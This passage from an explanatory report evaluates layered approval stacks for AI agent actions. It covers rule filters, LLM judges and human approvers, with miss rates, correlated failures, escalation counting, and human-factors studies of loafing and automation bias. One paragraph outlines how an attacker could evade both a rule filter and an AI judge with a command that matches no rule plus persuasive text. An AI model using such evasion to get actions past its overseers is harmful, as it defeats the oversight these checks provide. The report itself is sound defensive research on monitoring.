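These catches come with more false alarms. In Yang's May report, adding an AI judge to the rules cut lenient misses on the 630-action collection from 22 actions (6.4%) to one (0.3%), but raised false alarms from 2.1% to 4.8% of harmless actions. If only 10 actions in 10,000 were dangerous, those rates would mean about 270 extra false alarms for 0.6 extra catches, or roughly 440 per extra catch. The true ratio could be lower, since a test collection probably contains more suspicious-looking harmless actions than ordinary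 work does.

### A better filter that added nothing

Yang found that how well an approval layer performs on its own can be a poor guide to what it adds to a stack, though teams usually judge layers this way.

Yang's project already had extra rules for cloud services. Adding them to the filter lowered its strict miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it still caught the same 86 of the 98 misses.

On the 189-action collection, the extra rules caught 15 more dangerous actions under the strict count, but all four judges had already caught every one. The rules also caught two more on the 630-action collection, but every three-judge stack had already caught both. In the June report, the extra rules raised accuracy on cloud identities and secrets from 40% to 70% but left accuracy on database actions at 29%. They worked mainly where the danger was evident from the text itself, and the judges were already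 good at many of those cases, which may explain the overlap.

A weak check can contribute something even when a substantial improvement to a better check adds nothing. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of dangerous actions on its own, but it caught nine of the 98 misses. That doesn't make it a good layer, because the full filter caught almost ten times as many.

Yang's result concerns one set of extra rules and fewer than 20 newly caught actions, so other improvements could add more. There was also little left to gain, since only 12 of the 98 misses got past the original filter. The lesson is to write new rules for actions that the whole stack misses, because rules based on the filter's own misses may repeat the judges' work.

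### Independence is not competence

A layer can fail independently of the others and still miss many dangerous actions. Suppose a judge misses 10% of dangerous actions. Paired with an independent filter that misses 6%, the two together miss 0.6%, but with a filter that misses 53%, they miss 5.3%, nearly nine times as many. Both pairs are worth exactly two layers on Yang's measure, because it compares each stack's miss rate with the miss rates of its own layers.

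The filter's real performance varied by about this much. It missed around 6% of dangerous actions in each of the first two collections, but 46 of 87 (52.9%) in the 189-action collection. Its default rules did not cover that collection's domain, and no attacker had tried to get around them.

This also changed which stack was better. On the 630-action collection, a filter with a judge did better than a pair of judges in all 12 of Yang's comparisons under the strict count. On the 189-action collection, it did better in only one of 12. Yang therefore withdrew an earlier headline claim that filter-and-judge stacks are better.

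A company whose agent manages cloud accounts should therefore not expect a general-purpose filter to perform as it did in the combined results. Yang recommends choosing layers that work in different ways and then testing them together. The test should use the kinds of action the company's agent will propose, because those would expose the filter's weakness.

### Whether an escalation counts as a catch

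GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to human review. The other judges sent between 2 and 17, and the filter sent three. Whether those escalations count as catches changed five of Yang's conclusions:

| Result | Escalations count as catches | Escalations count as misses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Correlation between its misses and other judges' misses | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
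| Comparisons on the 630 actions in which a filter and judge clearly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Misses by the three Claude judges that GPT-5.5 catches | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers for GPT-5.5 and a Claude judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

Yang describes all five as reversals, though some are better seen as changes in size. For instance, the apparent advantage of mixing vendors shrinks by about half but does not disappear. GPT-5.5's miss rate changes far more, taking the model from easily the best judge under the lenient count to only slightly better than Opus under the strict count.

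The lenient count is accurate only if the person reviewing escalations stops every dangerous action escalated to them, and the strict count only if they stop none. If they stopped half, GPT-5.5 and the approver would together miss about 5.6% of dangerous actions.

Under the lenient count, a judge that escalated everything would have a miss rate of zero, even though the approver made every decision. If nobody reviews escalations, the result depends on what the software does while it waits. If it eventually runs the action, the strict count is right. If it refuses to run anything without approval, escalating an action blocks it, and harmless work that gets escalated is never done.

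A stack evaluation should therefore report both counts, as Yang recommends. A better one would also send the escalated actions to real approvers and measure what they stop. Yang's test had no human layer, so evidence on how often people catch dangerous actions has to come from other studies.

### How well the result holds up

Yang repeated the test with fixed versions of the Claude judges. The performance of individual judges changed a great deal, but the pattern of overlap was more stable. Sonnet 5 had missed 95 dangerous actions under the lenient count, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. Sonnet 4.6 also raised false alarms on 76 of the 379 harmless actions, compared with four for Sonnet 5. Pairs of judges were still worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers under the strict count, and the filter with a judge was worth 1.88 to 2.18.

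The repeat was partly a response to a problem in the main test. Yang had requested Opus 5, but Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was a field recording which model had responded. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the dangerous actions in the 189-action collection but only 32% of those in the 300-action collection. Without that field, a difference between models could have been mistaken for a difference between kinds of action. A company that tests its approval stack should therefore record which model answers each request, both during the test and afterwards.

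The result was weaker on actions from another team. Yang used 558 short command-line programs from *RedCode* (2024), a benchmark by Guo, Liu and colleagues that tests whether coding agents run risky code. Language models had translated the programs from risky Python code. Yang labelled all 558 as dangerous, but the filter missed 431 and the judges missed between 336 and 407 under the strict count.

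The filter still overlapped less with the judges than the judges did with one another. On a scale where 0 is the floor and 1 is independence, filter-and-judge pairs scored 0.43 to 0.49, and pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. But the filter-and-judge pairs were further from independence than in the main test, where they scored 0.86 to 1.10. A company that relied on the multiplication rule for actions like these would overestimate its protection even with a filter in the stack.

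### Why independence remains unproved

A small test can fail to detect a real correlation, so a non-significant result does not prove that layers are independent. Yang therefore also tested for independence directly, using the odds ratio, which is the odds that the judge misses an action the filter missed divided by the odds that it misses one the filter caught. A ratio of 1 means independence. After seeing earlier results but before collecting the new Claude verdicts, Yang decided that a pair of layers would pass only if the data showed that its ratio was between 0.5 and 2.

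No filter-and-judge pair passed. For three pairs, the test was too small for them to pass even if the layers had been independent. With GPT-5.5, for example, the data were consistent with any ratio from 0.31 to 10, because the layers had only two joint misses under the lenient count. For the filter and Sonnet, the range was 0.36 to 1.35. That pair failed because its layers might share fewer misses than independent layers would, which would be good for safety.

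All four pairs passed an easier test, which required only a correlation below 0.30. One pair was GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, whose misses were clearly connected (odds ratio 8.5). Yang concluded that the easier test could not certify independence.

### The role of difficulty

Judges may miss the same actions because those actions are hard for any checker, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, or because language models share a particular weakness. To separate these explanations, Yang scored each action's difficulty by how many layers outside the pair had missed it, then compared actions of similar difficulty.

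Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on which layers supplied the difficulty score and how Yang counted escalations. Including the filter in the score lowered the share, probably because the filter's misses are a poor guide to what a language model finds hard. The unexplained part could come from a shared weakness or from difficulty that the score didn't capture. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) also found that difficulty explains much of the shared failure among defences against prompts designed to make a chatbot misbehave.

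Yang also found that disguised commands, such as those in encoded text, did not explain the overlap. They got past both judges in a pair less often than other dangerous actions did, although the numbers were small.

If gates miss the same actions because those actions are hard to assess, a more capable judge or better evidence about the action may help. If they miss them because language models share a weakness, a different kind of check is more promising. A company can measure its stack's protection without knowing the cause, because the joint miss rate is the same either way.

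### Attackers who study the stack

The dangerous actions in Yang's test included disguised commands, but nobody revised the actions to defeat the layers after seeing which ones got through.

A determined attacker could get past both layers much more often than a joint miss rate of 1% on a fixed collection of actions suggests. Someone who knew the rules could write a command that matched none of them and add text meant to persuade the judge that the command was harmless. After finding one action that gets past both layers, the attacker can use it repeatedly. The joint miss rate is a better guide to accidental harm, provided the agent's mistakes resemble the test actions.

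### Later evidence from hospital records

A November study, Ghafouri's *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), supports the main pattern in a different setting. Ghafouri copied correct runs by AI agents in a simulated hospital record system, along with scripted correct runs, and inserted one mistake into each copy. Some copies had a medicine dose ten times too high, and others skipped a required laboratory check. Six openly available AI models and a rule-based checker then looked for the 416 mistakes.

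The checker caught 71% and a majority vote of the judges caught 87%. Together they caught 97%, close to the 96% expected if their misses were independent. But combining six judges helped only slightly. On a scale where 1 means flagging every faulty run and no correct ones, the best single judge scored 0.81 and all six together scored about 0.85. Ghafouri attributes the small gain to overlapping errors.

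The combination worked because the checker and the judges tended to miss different types of mistake. The checker caught none of the 60 wrong medical codes, while the judges' majority caught all of them. When an agent misreported a value from a patient's record, the majority caught only 35% of cases, while the checker caught 70%. For each of the other seven types, either the checker or the majority caught every case, so every mistake that both missed was a misreported value. The combined result would have been worse with more mistakes of that type.

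In Ghafouri's study, showing judges the record system's responses as well as the agent's actions raised their average score by 0.39. Showing them the agent's reasoning did not improve the overall score and made them worse at noticing misreported values. In some cases, a judge acknowledged in its explanation that a value contradicted the record but still called the run safe.

This independently supports combining rules with a judge, but it does not repeat Yang's test. The checker had access to the full patient record, and Ghafouri combined the judges by majority vote instead of giving each a veto. The inserted mistakes may also be easier to recognise than the ones agents make themselves. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (Zhang, 2026), also from November, still lists as a "key unanswered question" whether an agent's protective layers fail independently enough.

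Neither Yang nor Ghafouri included a human approver, so neither study shows whether people check less carefully when a filter and a judge check too.

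## Laboratory experiments on two people sharing a check

Psychologists test whether people check less when someone else checks too by giving one group a checking task to do alone and another group the same task with a partner. The comparison can show whether each person makes less effort with a partner and whether the pair still catches more than one person would. Both can be true, because two people who each make slightly less effort may still do more in total than one person working alone.

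### Watching the same system at the same time

Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested whether a second crew member helps when both are watching an automated system. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes the set-up. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 in crews of two. They flew a simple simulated aircraft while a computer aid announced events that needed a response, such as a gauge in its red zone. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could have avoided every error by checking them.

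On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Crews did no better than individuals on either measure. If two people each missed 31% of the unannounced events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time.

This result does not establish that crew members loafed, because Skitka did not measure how often anyone looked at the gauges. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, and only the pilot pressed the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed a fault had to tell the pilot. Crews of real pilots made similar errors in a companion NASA simulation, but it included no lone pilots for comparison.

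Skitka also tested several remedies. Teaching students about the two kinds of error beforehand cut the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6, but didn't reduce missed events. Neither telling them they must verify every instruction nor adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen made a significant difference. An approval screen that reminds people to review carefully may also make little difference.

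Later experiments recorded effort directly. Domeinski, Wagner and colleagues (2007) had people supervise an automated process in a simulated chemical plant and tracked how often they checked its decisions. Those who believed a partner was also supervising it checked less often. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, found the same with 46 participants. Those with a partner were also more likely to miss unexpected failures.

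These two studies show loafing by individuals, but not whether a second person is worth having, because neither compared a pair's combined checks with one person's. The comparison would have been difficult anyway, because people working alone already checked so much that a pair had little room to do better.

### What a pair checks in total

Cymek and colleagues made that comparison in 2016. Their 36 participants, all but one of them students, worked in another simulated chemical plant, where they simultaneously did sums to order supplies, adjusted valves to change the coolant, and supervised an automated controller. In each of 144 trials, the controller reported the state of a reaction chamber, such as a high temperature, and the action it would take. To check the report fully, participants had to click to see two readings. If they clicked on nothing within five seconds, they could no longer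 check it, and the next chamber soon appeared.

Some participants worked alone. The others each met a partner and were told that both would supervise the controller, that each would remain solely responsible for the other two jobs, and that only the pair's joint result would count. A partition kept the partners from seeing each other's screens. The computers were not actually connected. Cymek and colleagues combined the partners' records afterwards and counted a trial as checked if at least one partner had checked it fully.

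| | Trials fully checked (of 144) | Trials left unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 | 32 |
| One person who believed a partner was checking | 85 | 59 |
| Both partners together | 125 | 19 |
| Two independent people at solo effort (calculated) | 137 | 7 |

People with a partner made about a quarter fewer checks than people working alone. The last row shows how the pair would have performed without that drop. People working alone checked 78% of trials, so two people checking independently at that rate would both skip a trial only about 5% of the time.

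Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel the whole benefit of a second person, because the difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant. If pairs and individuals performed equally well, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time. But with so few pairs, the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage. Taken at face value, the averages suggest that the pairs kept about half the benefit that two independent people would have brought.

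The shortfall came from lower effort, or loafing, rather than correlated failure. Two people who each checked 85 trials independently would together cover about 119. The pairs covered slightly more, so there is no sign that partners tended to skip the same trials.

Fatigue is not a good explanation either, because it should have affected both groups. Over the 48 minutes, the lone participants gradually checked more, perhaps because they were getting better at the task, while those with partners checked slightly less. The pairs were ahead in the first two of the twelve blocks of trials, but then lost most of their advantage. Nobody knows whether they would lose all of it over a working day.

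When asked afterwards, people with partners reported as much motivation as those who worked alone, though they recognised that they were not solely responsible for supervising the controller. People may not report an effect that shows up in their behaviour, as in Darley and Latané's seizure experiment. But a short questionnaire given to 36 people could easily miss a difference in motivation.

The controller never made a mistake during the experiment. People learn to trust automation under such conditions, but it also meant the study measured checks, not missed failures.

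### Individual feedback

Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, measured the failures that participants missed in two experiments. Participants supervised an automated system alongside other work, either alone or with a partner. Some of those with partners expected only the team to be evaluated, while others expected feedback on their own performance after the session.

Participants who expected only a team evaluation made fewer checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer failures. Together, two partners did no better than one person. Participants who expected individual feedback performed about as well as people working alone, and their pairs did better than one person.

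How much harm a 25% drop does depends on how well people perform alone. Two approvers who would each catch 90% of dangerous actions alone would drop to 67.5% each, roughly the break-even point calculated earlier, so the second person would add nothing. If each would catch only 60% alone, the same drop leaves each with 45%, but together they catch 70% if their misses are independent. A second approver therefore helps least when approvers are already very good, unless something keeps both working at full effort.

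Manzey and colleagues had already found that people loafed less when they expected individual feedback. This supports the prediction by Latané and colleagues that people keep up their effort when others can identify and evaluate their work. In Cymek's experiments, the feedback was due only after the session, so the expectation alone was enough to reduce loafing. But participants had no time to find out whether the evaluation mattered. An approver who received the same scores every month, with no consequences, might stop caring about them.

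### Checking after someone else

Most approval stacks run checks in sequence, and the designer can choose whether the second person sees the first person's verdict. Cymek and Manzey (2022) tested both arrangements in two experiments where participants did quality control in simulated chemical production, again alongside other tasks.

When the check was blinded, neither the first nor the second checker reduced their effort. When the second checker could see the verdicts of a highly reliable first checker, the second checker checked much less than people working alone and found fewer defects. These participants did not put the freed-up effort into the task they alone were responsible for. First checkers worked as hard as people working alone, even though they knew somebody would check after them. In both experiments, teams found more defects than individuals.

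Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, repeated the comparison with a single task modelled on breast-cancer screening. Participants searched 320 noisy grey images for the letter E while ignoring the letter F. One image in ten contained a target, and there were 36 targets in total. Each image was blurred until the participant moved a sharpening tool over it with the mouse, so Cymek could record how much of the image each person searched and for how long. A coloured frame put participants under mild time pressure.

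In the blinded experiment, 60 people inspected the images either alone, as the first inspector in a pair, or as the second. All three groups searched for similar lengths of time and covered 87% to 89% of each image. People working alone found 40% of the targets, and pairs found 71%. Two people working independently at the solo rate would have found about 64%.

In the second experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks that they believed their partner had made but that Cymek had scripted. For the first three-quarters of the images, the marks showed every target and contained no errors. The last quarter had no marks, as if a reliable colleague had become tired, so the second inspector had to find all nine remaining targets unaided.

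| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded: targets found | 40% | 50% | 46% | 71% |
| Marks visible: targets found in the last quarter | 36% | 44% | 34% | 67% |
| Marks visible: seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Marks visible: false alarms over 320 images | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

Second inspectors who saw the marks spent 21% less time on each image than first inspectors did. This gap is weak evidence of loafing, because the second inspectors spent only 8% less time than people working alone, and that difference was not significant. The gap came mostly from the first inspectors, who spent longer than people working alone, though this difference fell just short of significance. They may have worked harder because they knew that a partner would see their marks, the audience effect that Latané and colleagues describe.

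Seeing the marks did not noticeably harm detection either. When the scripted partner stopped marking targets, second inspectors found 34% of them, while people working alone found 36%. The most visible change was that second inspectors raised far fewer false alarms than people working alone, so they seem to have become more reluctant to add marks of their own. The pairs still raised more false alarms than individuals did, because of the first inspectors.

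Second inspectors may also have known they were doing less. They agreed less strongly than first inspectors that they had worked as hard as they would have alone (5.2 against 6.1 on a seven-point scale), though the difference was just short of significance. Cymek suggests that they consciously decided to do a quick check. If so, it would make sense to explain to second checkers why a full check matters. An explanation would help less if they didn't notice they were doing less.

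Visible and blinded checks produced almost the same team results, so the experiments don't show that either arrangement is better overall. They also leave out some difficulties of a real approval stack. Cymek's computers were not connected, so second inspectors never saw the marks of a real first inspector, who would typically have found fewer than half the targets. Pairs also received credit for any target that either partner marked, as in a stack where any checker can block an action. The results might be worse if the second person could clear an action that the first had stopped.

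The targets were random letters in random noise, which probably helped the pairs. In the blinded experiment, the first and second inspectors together found almost as many targets as they would have if their misses had been independent. Two people approving an AI agent's actions are more likely than these inspectors to miss the same thing, because a dangerous script with a harmless name can mislead both of them.

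### Partners who make mistakes

The first checker in Cymek and Manzey's experiment with visible verdicts was highly reliable, and people seem to respond differently to a less reliable partner. In *Redundant systems influences on performance*, Conte and Jacobs (1997) had people look for errors in a document. According to Cymek, people who followed a highly reliable checker spent less time and missed more errors, but people who followed a less reliable one did not. Domeinski and colleagues found that people could even increase their effort to make up for a poor partner.

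Bertović (2016) found no loafing in two experiments on materials testing, in which participants searched ultrasound images of a copper part for cracks and other flaws. In the first experiment, people who expected a second inspector to follow them found as many flaws as people working alone. In the second, all participants inspected images after someone who had found only 66% of the flaws. Participants who were told that this person was highly experienced found as many flaws as those who were not, perhaps because they could see how much the first inspector had missed. Because everyone in this experiment had a partner, it can't show whether either group made less effort than people working alone would have.

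These results fit Karau and Williams's theory of effort, but they make its most pessimistic version look unlikely, at least for human partners. In the earlier illustration, an approver's catch rate halved when paired with a layer that missed half of all dangerous actions. None of these experiments showed a comparable drop with a mediocre partner. The risk appears to be greater with a partner who is nearly always right, because people then relax and let the partner's rare mistakes through.

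### Why the results differ

The earlier experiments don't support the conclusion that blinded checks prevent loafing. In the 2016 experiment by Cymek and colleagues, partners checked a quarter less even though they could not see each other's results. Participants in both that experiment and the blinded inspection experiment expected only a team evaluation. Hiding the first result is therefore not enough to explain why people loafed in the 2016 experiment but not in the blinded inspection experiment.

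Other differences may matter more. The partners in 2016 had met and worked at the same time, while those in the blinded inspection experiment were strangers who worked one after the other. The 2016 participants also had three jobs to do. Cymek suspects that people under a heavy workload are more likely to neglect a job that somebody else is also doing. This would fit the finding that people loafed more in the chemical production experiments than in the image search, but nobody has compared the same check with and without other work. If Cymek is right, an approver who handles requests between other duties would loaf more than someone whose only job is to approve them.

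McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023) reviewed earlier research in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*. They searched for studies in high-risk industries other than healthcare and found nine: two on aviation, three on chemical manufacturing, and four psychology studies of proofreading and visual search. Two people did not detect more errors than one in any of the nine. This conflicts with Cymek and Manzey's results and with Cymek's later inspection experiments, where pairs clearly did better. A finding of no advantage is also weaker evidence when studies are small, and McMullan and colleagues rated most of the nine as only fair in quality.

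Small samples limit the evidence both for and against loafing. Cymek chose the number of participants in the blinded inspection experiment so that it would probably detect a large difference between groups, so the result is stronger evidence against a large drop in effort than against a drop of 10%. The claims of loafing also rest on small groups, although several experiments on simultaneous monitoring support them. Those experiments are not fully independent, because Cymek or Manzey worked on most of them and they used similar simulated plants.

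The participants were also mostly young people with no experience of the task, many of them students. They worked for about an hour for 15 or 20 euros, and nobody was hurt if they missed a fault. Professionals who would have to answer for a real accident might check more carefully. But participants know a researcher is recording them, and Cymek expects that loafing could be greater in workplaces where people feel less observed. The results show that loafing can happen and that some arrangements reduce it, but a company can't use the percentages to predict how much its own approvers would miss.

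### Joint approval of something harmful

In the experiments so far, everyone wanted to find the fault. Organisations may also add a second approver to stop a colleague from knowingly approving something harmful. They call this the four-eyes principle and often recommend it against corruption, since a briber would have to persuade two people instead of one.

*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested the principle with 192 participants. In the game, a client could offer a bribe to an official. If the official accepted it and returned the favour, the client gained 16 units, the official paid 4, and outsiders lost 24. The outsiders were either other participants or a medical charity that received a smaller donation. The same people played together for ten rounds.

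In some groups, two officials had to agree. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they had not agreed by then, the honest choice applied, so either official could block a dishonest one.

With one official, 25% of possible deals ended in successful corruption. If two officials had each behaved like a lone official and decided independently, the rate would have been about 6%, or somewhat higher because a large bribe tempts both. Instead, it rose to 47% when each received the full bribe and to 42% when they shared it.

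This happened partly because honest officials gave in. When the two initially disagreed, the deal still went through 73% of the time with full bribes and 53% of the time with shared bribes. Few of their messages to each other mentioned the harm to others. More than half contained arguments about how to earn more from the client in later rounds, and when someone did raise the harm, an argument for profit usually followed.

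Persuasion is only part of the explanation. Even if every initial disagreement had counted as a refusal, 24% of deals would have succeeded with full bribes and 22% with shared ones, about as many as with a single official. The pairs may have learned in earlier rounds that cooperating with the client paid well. Schikora found that the pairs rejected small bribes and rewarded large ones more consistently than individuals did, which encouraged clients to pay more.

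In experiments in China and Germany, Frank, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, also found that groups were generally more corrupt than individuals, both in offering and in taking bribes. German women were the exception. But Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, found some support for the four-eyes principle. Requiring two people to agree before offering a bribe made no difference when participants played the game once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

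Participants could talk to each other in the experiments by Schikora and by Frank and colleagues, but not in the one by Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch. In a student seminar paper, *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, Horten (2018) tested whether this matters. Two officials each decided whether to accept a bribe, which succeeded only if both accepted. In half of the conditions, they could first chat for 30 seconds.

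Each official accepted about as often with the chat (52% of the time) as without it (50%), but the chat led the two officials to make the same choice more often. Without the chat, both accepted 25% of bribes, exactly what the multiplication rule predicts for two independent officials. With it, both accepted 41%, although the rule predicts 27%, so the two vetoes worked more like a single decision. The evidence is weak because the 177 participants played for snacks rather than the sums in the game, but it shows how a conversation can make two people's errors correlate without making either person less careful.

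Approvers of agent actions seldom get paid to say yes. They may still share an interest in approving, such as meeting a deadline, and one may talk the other out of a refusal. Discussion can also help, as when one approver knows that the supposedly unused database still holds customer orders. Asking both for a verdict before they talk would not be enough to protect a refusal, because Schikora's officials gave their verdicts first and often changed their minds afterwards. A company could instead let the first refusal stand until someone outside the pair has reviewed it.

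## Laboratory experiments on people who share a check with a machine

The effects found when people share a check with each other might not appear when the other checker is an AI, because an AI cannot resent a lazy colleague or take the blame for a mistake. Researchers have tested this with a robot, software that reads mammograms, and an AI fact-checker. People who saw the machine's verdict often became worse at catching its mistakes, though not always because they put in visibly less effort.

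These experiments measure three things: felt responsibility, which is how far people say an outcome was up to them; effort, such as the time they spend checking or the sources they open; and the errors they catch. Catching errors matters most to a company, but the other two are easier to observe.

### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) analysed data from 42 students who searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The students sharpened blurred images with the mouse, as in Cymek's image search with human partners, which let the researchers track their search.

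Some participants worked alone while a robot arm inspected other boards nearby. The rest received boards that the robot had apparently checked first, with red marks around the defects. The robot's inspections were staged, and the experimenters had scripted the marks. The marks showed all 72 defects on the first 240 boards but missed five of the 24 defects on the last 80.

People working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups uncovered around 90% of each image, and both sped up from about 19 seconds per image to 11. They also gave similar ratings for how hard they had worked and how responsible they had felt.

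Cymek and colleagues infer that people working after the robot kept searching but paid less attention to what they saw. Speed alone can't explain the misses, because people working alone searched just as fast and found about 80% of all defects. The researchers cite an earlier experiment with an automated assistant, in which people opened the readings that revealed an error, did not notice the error and afterwards could not say what the readings had shown.

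The experiment did not measure attention directly, so other explanations remain possible. By the last block, people in the robot group had searched 240 boards without encountering an unmarked defect. They may have stopped expecting any, or hesitated to add a mark of their own. People working alone also had more practice at finding defects unaided. The difference in defects found is modest evidence too, since it is significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for a drop but not a rise.

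The person was still a useful second check. The robot missed five of 96 defects, and the robot and person together missed 1.7 on average. If the person had been as attentive as the people working alone, the pair would have missed only 0.8 on average. A company that tracked how long its approvers spent on each request, or whether they opened the script, would not have noticed this lower attention.

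The study had no group with a human partner, so it doesn't show whether people loaf more with a robot than with a colleague. An earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis, which Cymek and colleagues summarise, compared human and robot partners on a simple packing task. People packed equally well alone, with a person and with a robot, but tended to report the least effort with the robot.

### Radiologists who see the AI's marks

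Screening for breast cancer with AI is much like approving an action after seeing a risk score. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which ten readers from the UK's national screening programme examined 60 cases without AI, and again six weeks later with software that marked suspicious regions and scored them. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed.

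The median reader found 71% of those 14 cancers without the AI and 39% with it. The same readers examined the same images both times, so the difficulty of the cases cannot explain the drop. Eye-tracking showed that their fixation rate fell only slightly, from 0.47 per second to 0.44.

The study is small, and the AI round always came second. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set, so the experiment does not show how readers would treat a system that rarely fails, which they might trust more.

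The effect can be larger when the machine suggests a complete verdict. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Part of each gap may come from the correct suggestions improving accuracy.

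Experience also helped readers resist false alarms in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Inexperienced readers rated harmless scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven when the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers did so in 19 readings both with and without the AI.

### How a visible score ties the approver to the scorer

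The earlier shared-scorer example assumed an approver who follows a visible rating 60% of the time. The mammogram readers' drop from 71% to 39% matches what would happen if they followed the AI on 45% of the cancers it failed to flag and judged the rest as before (0.55 × 71% = 39%). The same calculation for the circuit boards gives 22%.

Suppose a scorer misses 10% of dangerous actions, and an approver responds to its score as the median mammogram reader did. If the score is hidden, the approver catches 71% of the scorer's misses, so 2.9% of dangerous actions get past both. If the approver sees the reassuring score, 6.1% get past both, even though the scorer and the approver's ability are unchanged.

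People's errors can be fairly separate from a model's when they haven't seen its output. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people rated how likely statements were to be true. When they had not seen the AI's ratings, the correlation between their ratings and the AI's was 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. Yang's AI judges had a median correlation of 0.43 between their misses. The measures differ, but they suggest that a human check can provide independence that a second AI judge lacks, if the person forms a separate opinion.

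People also tend to count shared evidence twice. If the approver and the scorer both think a database is unused because its name contains "test", the scorer's agreement adds no new evidence. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring said that people fail to account for this overlap, and suggested training AI tools to focus on information the person isn't already using.

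In another screening experiment, second readers often agreed with the first verdict, which they could see. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists review images that either an AI or another radiologist had already annotated. The second readers rejected 13 of the 316 cancers that the first reader had marked (4%), but missed 32 of the 52 that the first reader had missed (62%). Some of that gap reflects difficulty, since the missed cancers tended to be smaller. The second readers never examined the images unaided, so the study cannot separate the effect of difficulty from the influence of the first verdict.

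Readers are sometimes right to be reassured by a score. In the study by Taib and colleagues, readers cleared 39% of the healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked when they used the AI, up from 21% when they read without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such case, on which the AI displayed scores of 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers flagged the image without AI, and two flagged it with AI. The low scores may have persuaded readers to dismiss marks that looked suspicious.

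### Fact-checkers who save effort

Agarwal and colleagues measured both effort and accuracy in a much larger experiment. American adults judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, earning 35 cents for each correct answer and a chance at a further prize. They could search the web, and in some conditions they also saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates to match actual frequencies, so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true.

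Showing people the AI's rating reduced their effort. They used outside sources for 63% of statements with the rating and 69% without it, clicked a search link for 37% rather than 42%, and spent 44.6 seconds per statement rather than 48.3. They saved the most time when the AI was confident, with a saving of about seven seconds on statements it rated above 75% and one second on those it rated between 25% and 75%.

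Yet accuracy rose, because the AI's information was worth more than the checking it replaced:

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's rating | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's rating | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI where it is confident, people elsewhere without its rating | 74.7% |
| The AI where it is confident, people elsewhere with its rating | 74.9% |

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how accurate people would have been relying only on what they had found out themselves. That accuracy barely changed overall, although it fell by 2.7 percentage points on statements the AI rated as probably false. Much of the effort people gave up had therefore added little to their accuracy.

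People still did worse than the AI alone, more because of overconfidence than laziness. Of the statements participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. An earlier study of professional radiologists found the opposite pattern, so this result may not apply to expert approvers.

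The last two rows of the table suggest a practical design in which a company uses the score to decide which cases a person examines, then hides the score from that person. In the experiment, this lowered performance by only 0.2 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, the experiment counted both kinds of error equally, and in an approval stack the person would never see a dangerous action that the scorer confidently rated as safe.

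Agarwal and colleagues predict that a newer, better model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, would be right on 86.4% of the statements by itself, but that people who saw its ratings and made the final decision would be right on only 83.0%. The best combination of people and model would reach 86.7%, with people judging 14% of the statements. These figures assume that people would respond to the newer model's ratings as they did to GPT-4o's.

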